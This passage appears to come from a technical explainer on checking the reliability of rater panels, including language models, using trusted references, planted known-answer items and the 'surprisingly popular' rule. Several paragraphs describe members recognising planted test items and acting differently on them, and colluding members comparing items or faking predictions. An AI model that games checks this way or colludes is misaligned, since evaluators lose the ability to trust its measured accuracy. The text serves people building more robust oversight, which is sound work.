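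If the observer wrongly trusts one of the copies, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 60% for the good member and an impossible 112.5% for the other copy. The impossible value is a warning, but without the second copy the observer would have only the 60% estimate, which is plausible but wrong.

A trusted member's own errors look like errors common to the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab show that two trusted references can remove this effect for numerical scores. Suppose the panel's shared error has a variance of 0.5 and each reference's own error has a variance of 0.3. Measured against one reference, the shared error appears to have a variance of 0.8. The observer can instead measure the panel's errors against each reference and take the covariance of the two sets of results. If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, they cancel out and the covariance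 is the correct 0.5.

This is most credible when the references work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate judge. Two closely related language models could share an error, which would remain in the result. If every item can be checked exactly, as may be the case for code with a complete set of tests, Maia Polo and colleagues recommend using that check directly.

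### Planted items

Planted items have known answers and are mixed in with the others. Evaluators can score each member separately on these items, so they can identify a failing member even if the whole panel agrees with it. By the earlier calculation, about 47 planted items are enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 60%. Planted items reveal shared errors only if they include the kinds of items that members get wrong together.

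Steinhardt and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as translating a paragraph, have no single right answer to plant. They also doubt that planted items would work where raters collude, as students might when grading each other's work. The researchers instead rate a few randomly chosen items themselves after everyone else has finished. Raters can't treat these items differently because they don't know in advance which ones will be chosen.

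This also explains how their method can work when most raters are dishonest. If at least a quarter of the raters are reliable, they form a large group with similar ratings, and at most four separate groups can be that large. The observer's own ratings show which group to believe. The number of ratings the observer needs doesn't grow with the number of items, but halving the loss of quality in the selected items takes roughly four times as many ratings.

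A member can treat planted items differently whenever it can recognise them. If the items come from a public benchmark, a language model may have seen them in its training data. Their format may also set them apart from everyday requests. Colluding members can compare their items and notice which ones appear repeatedly. If a member is 95% accurate on planted items and 60% accurate on the rest, adding more planted items only gives a more precise estimate of the 95%.

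Agreement can provide a warning here. If an independent peer is 90% accurate on both kinds of items, this member would agree with it on 86% of the planted items but only 58% of the others. The gap doesn't prove that the member recognised the planted items, because they may be easier. Labelling some ordinary items would show whether its accuracy on them is lower.

### Members' predictions of each other's answers

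Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than predicted, even if most people reject it. It is meant for questions where a minority knows both the right answer and the common mistake, while the majority doesn't realise it is missing information.

Suppose seven of ten members answer "yes" to a trick question and three correctly answer "no". The seven predict that 90% of the panel will say "yes". The three predict 75%, because they anticipate that many members will make the mistake. The average prediction is 85.5% "yes" and 14.5% "no". Since 30% actually said "no", about twice the predicted share, the rule selects "no". Members that often disagree with the selected answers may be unreliable, even if they belong to the majority.

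The rule addresses mistakes shared by most of the panel, where agreement-based methods fail. It requires one extra question per item and members that can predict each other's answers reasonably well. For language models, that is a separate ability that the observer would have to test. Members that collude could also give false predictions to make their preferred answer look surprisingly popular.

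It also needs enough members that give the right answer. In the earlier panel of eight ordinary members and one better one, the correct answer to a trick question gets an average of 1.7 votes out of nine. On other questions, the wrong answer gets an average of 0.9. Even an observer who knew these averages exactly would have to detect a difference of less than one vote, which chance will often hide on a single question. If all the members make the same mistake and predict that everyone else will agree, no answer is more popular than predicted, so the error goes undetected.
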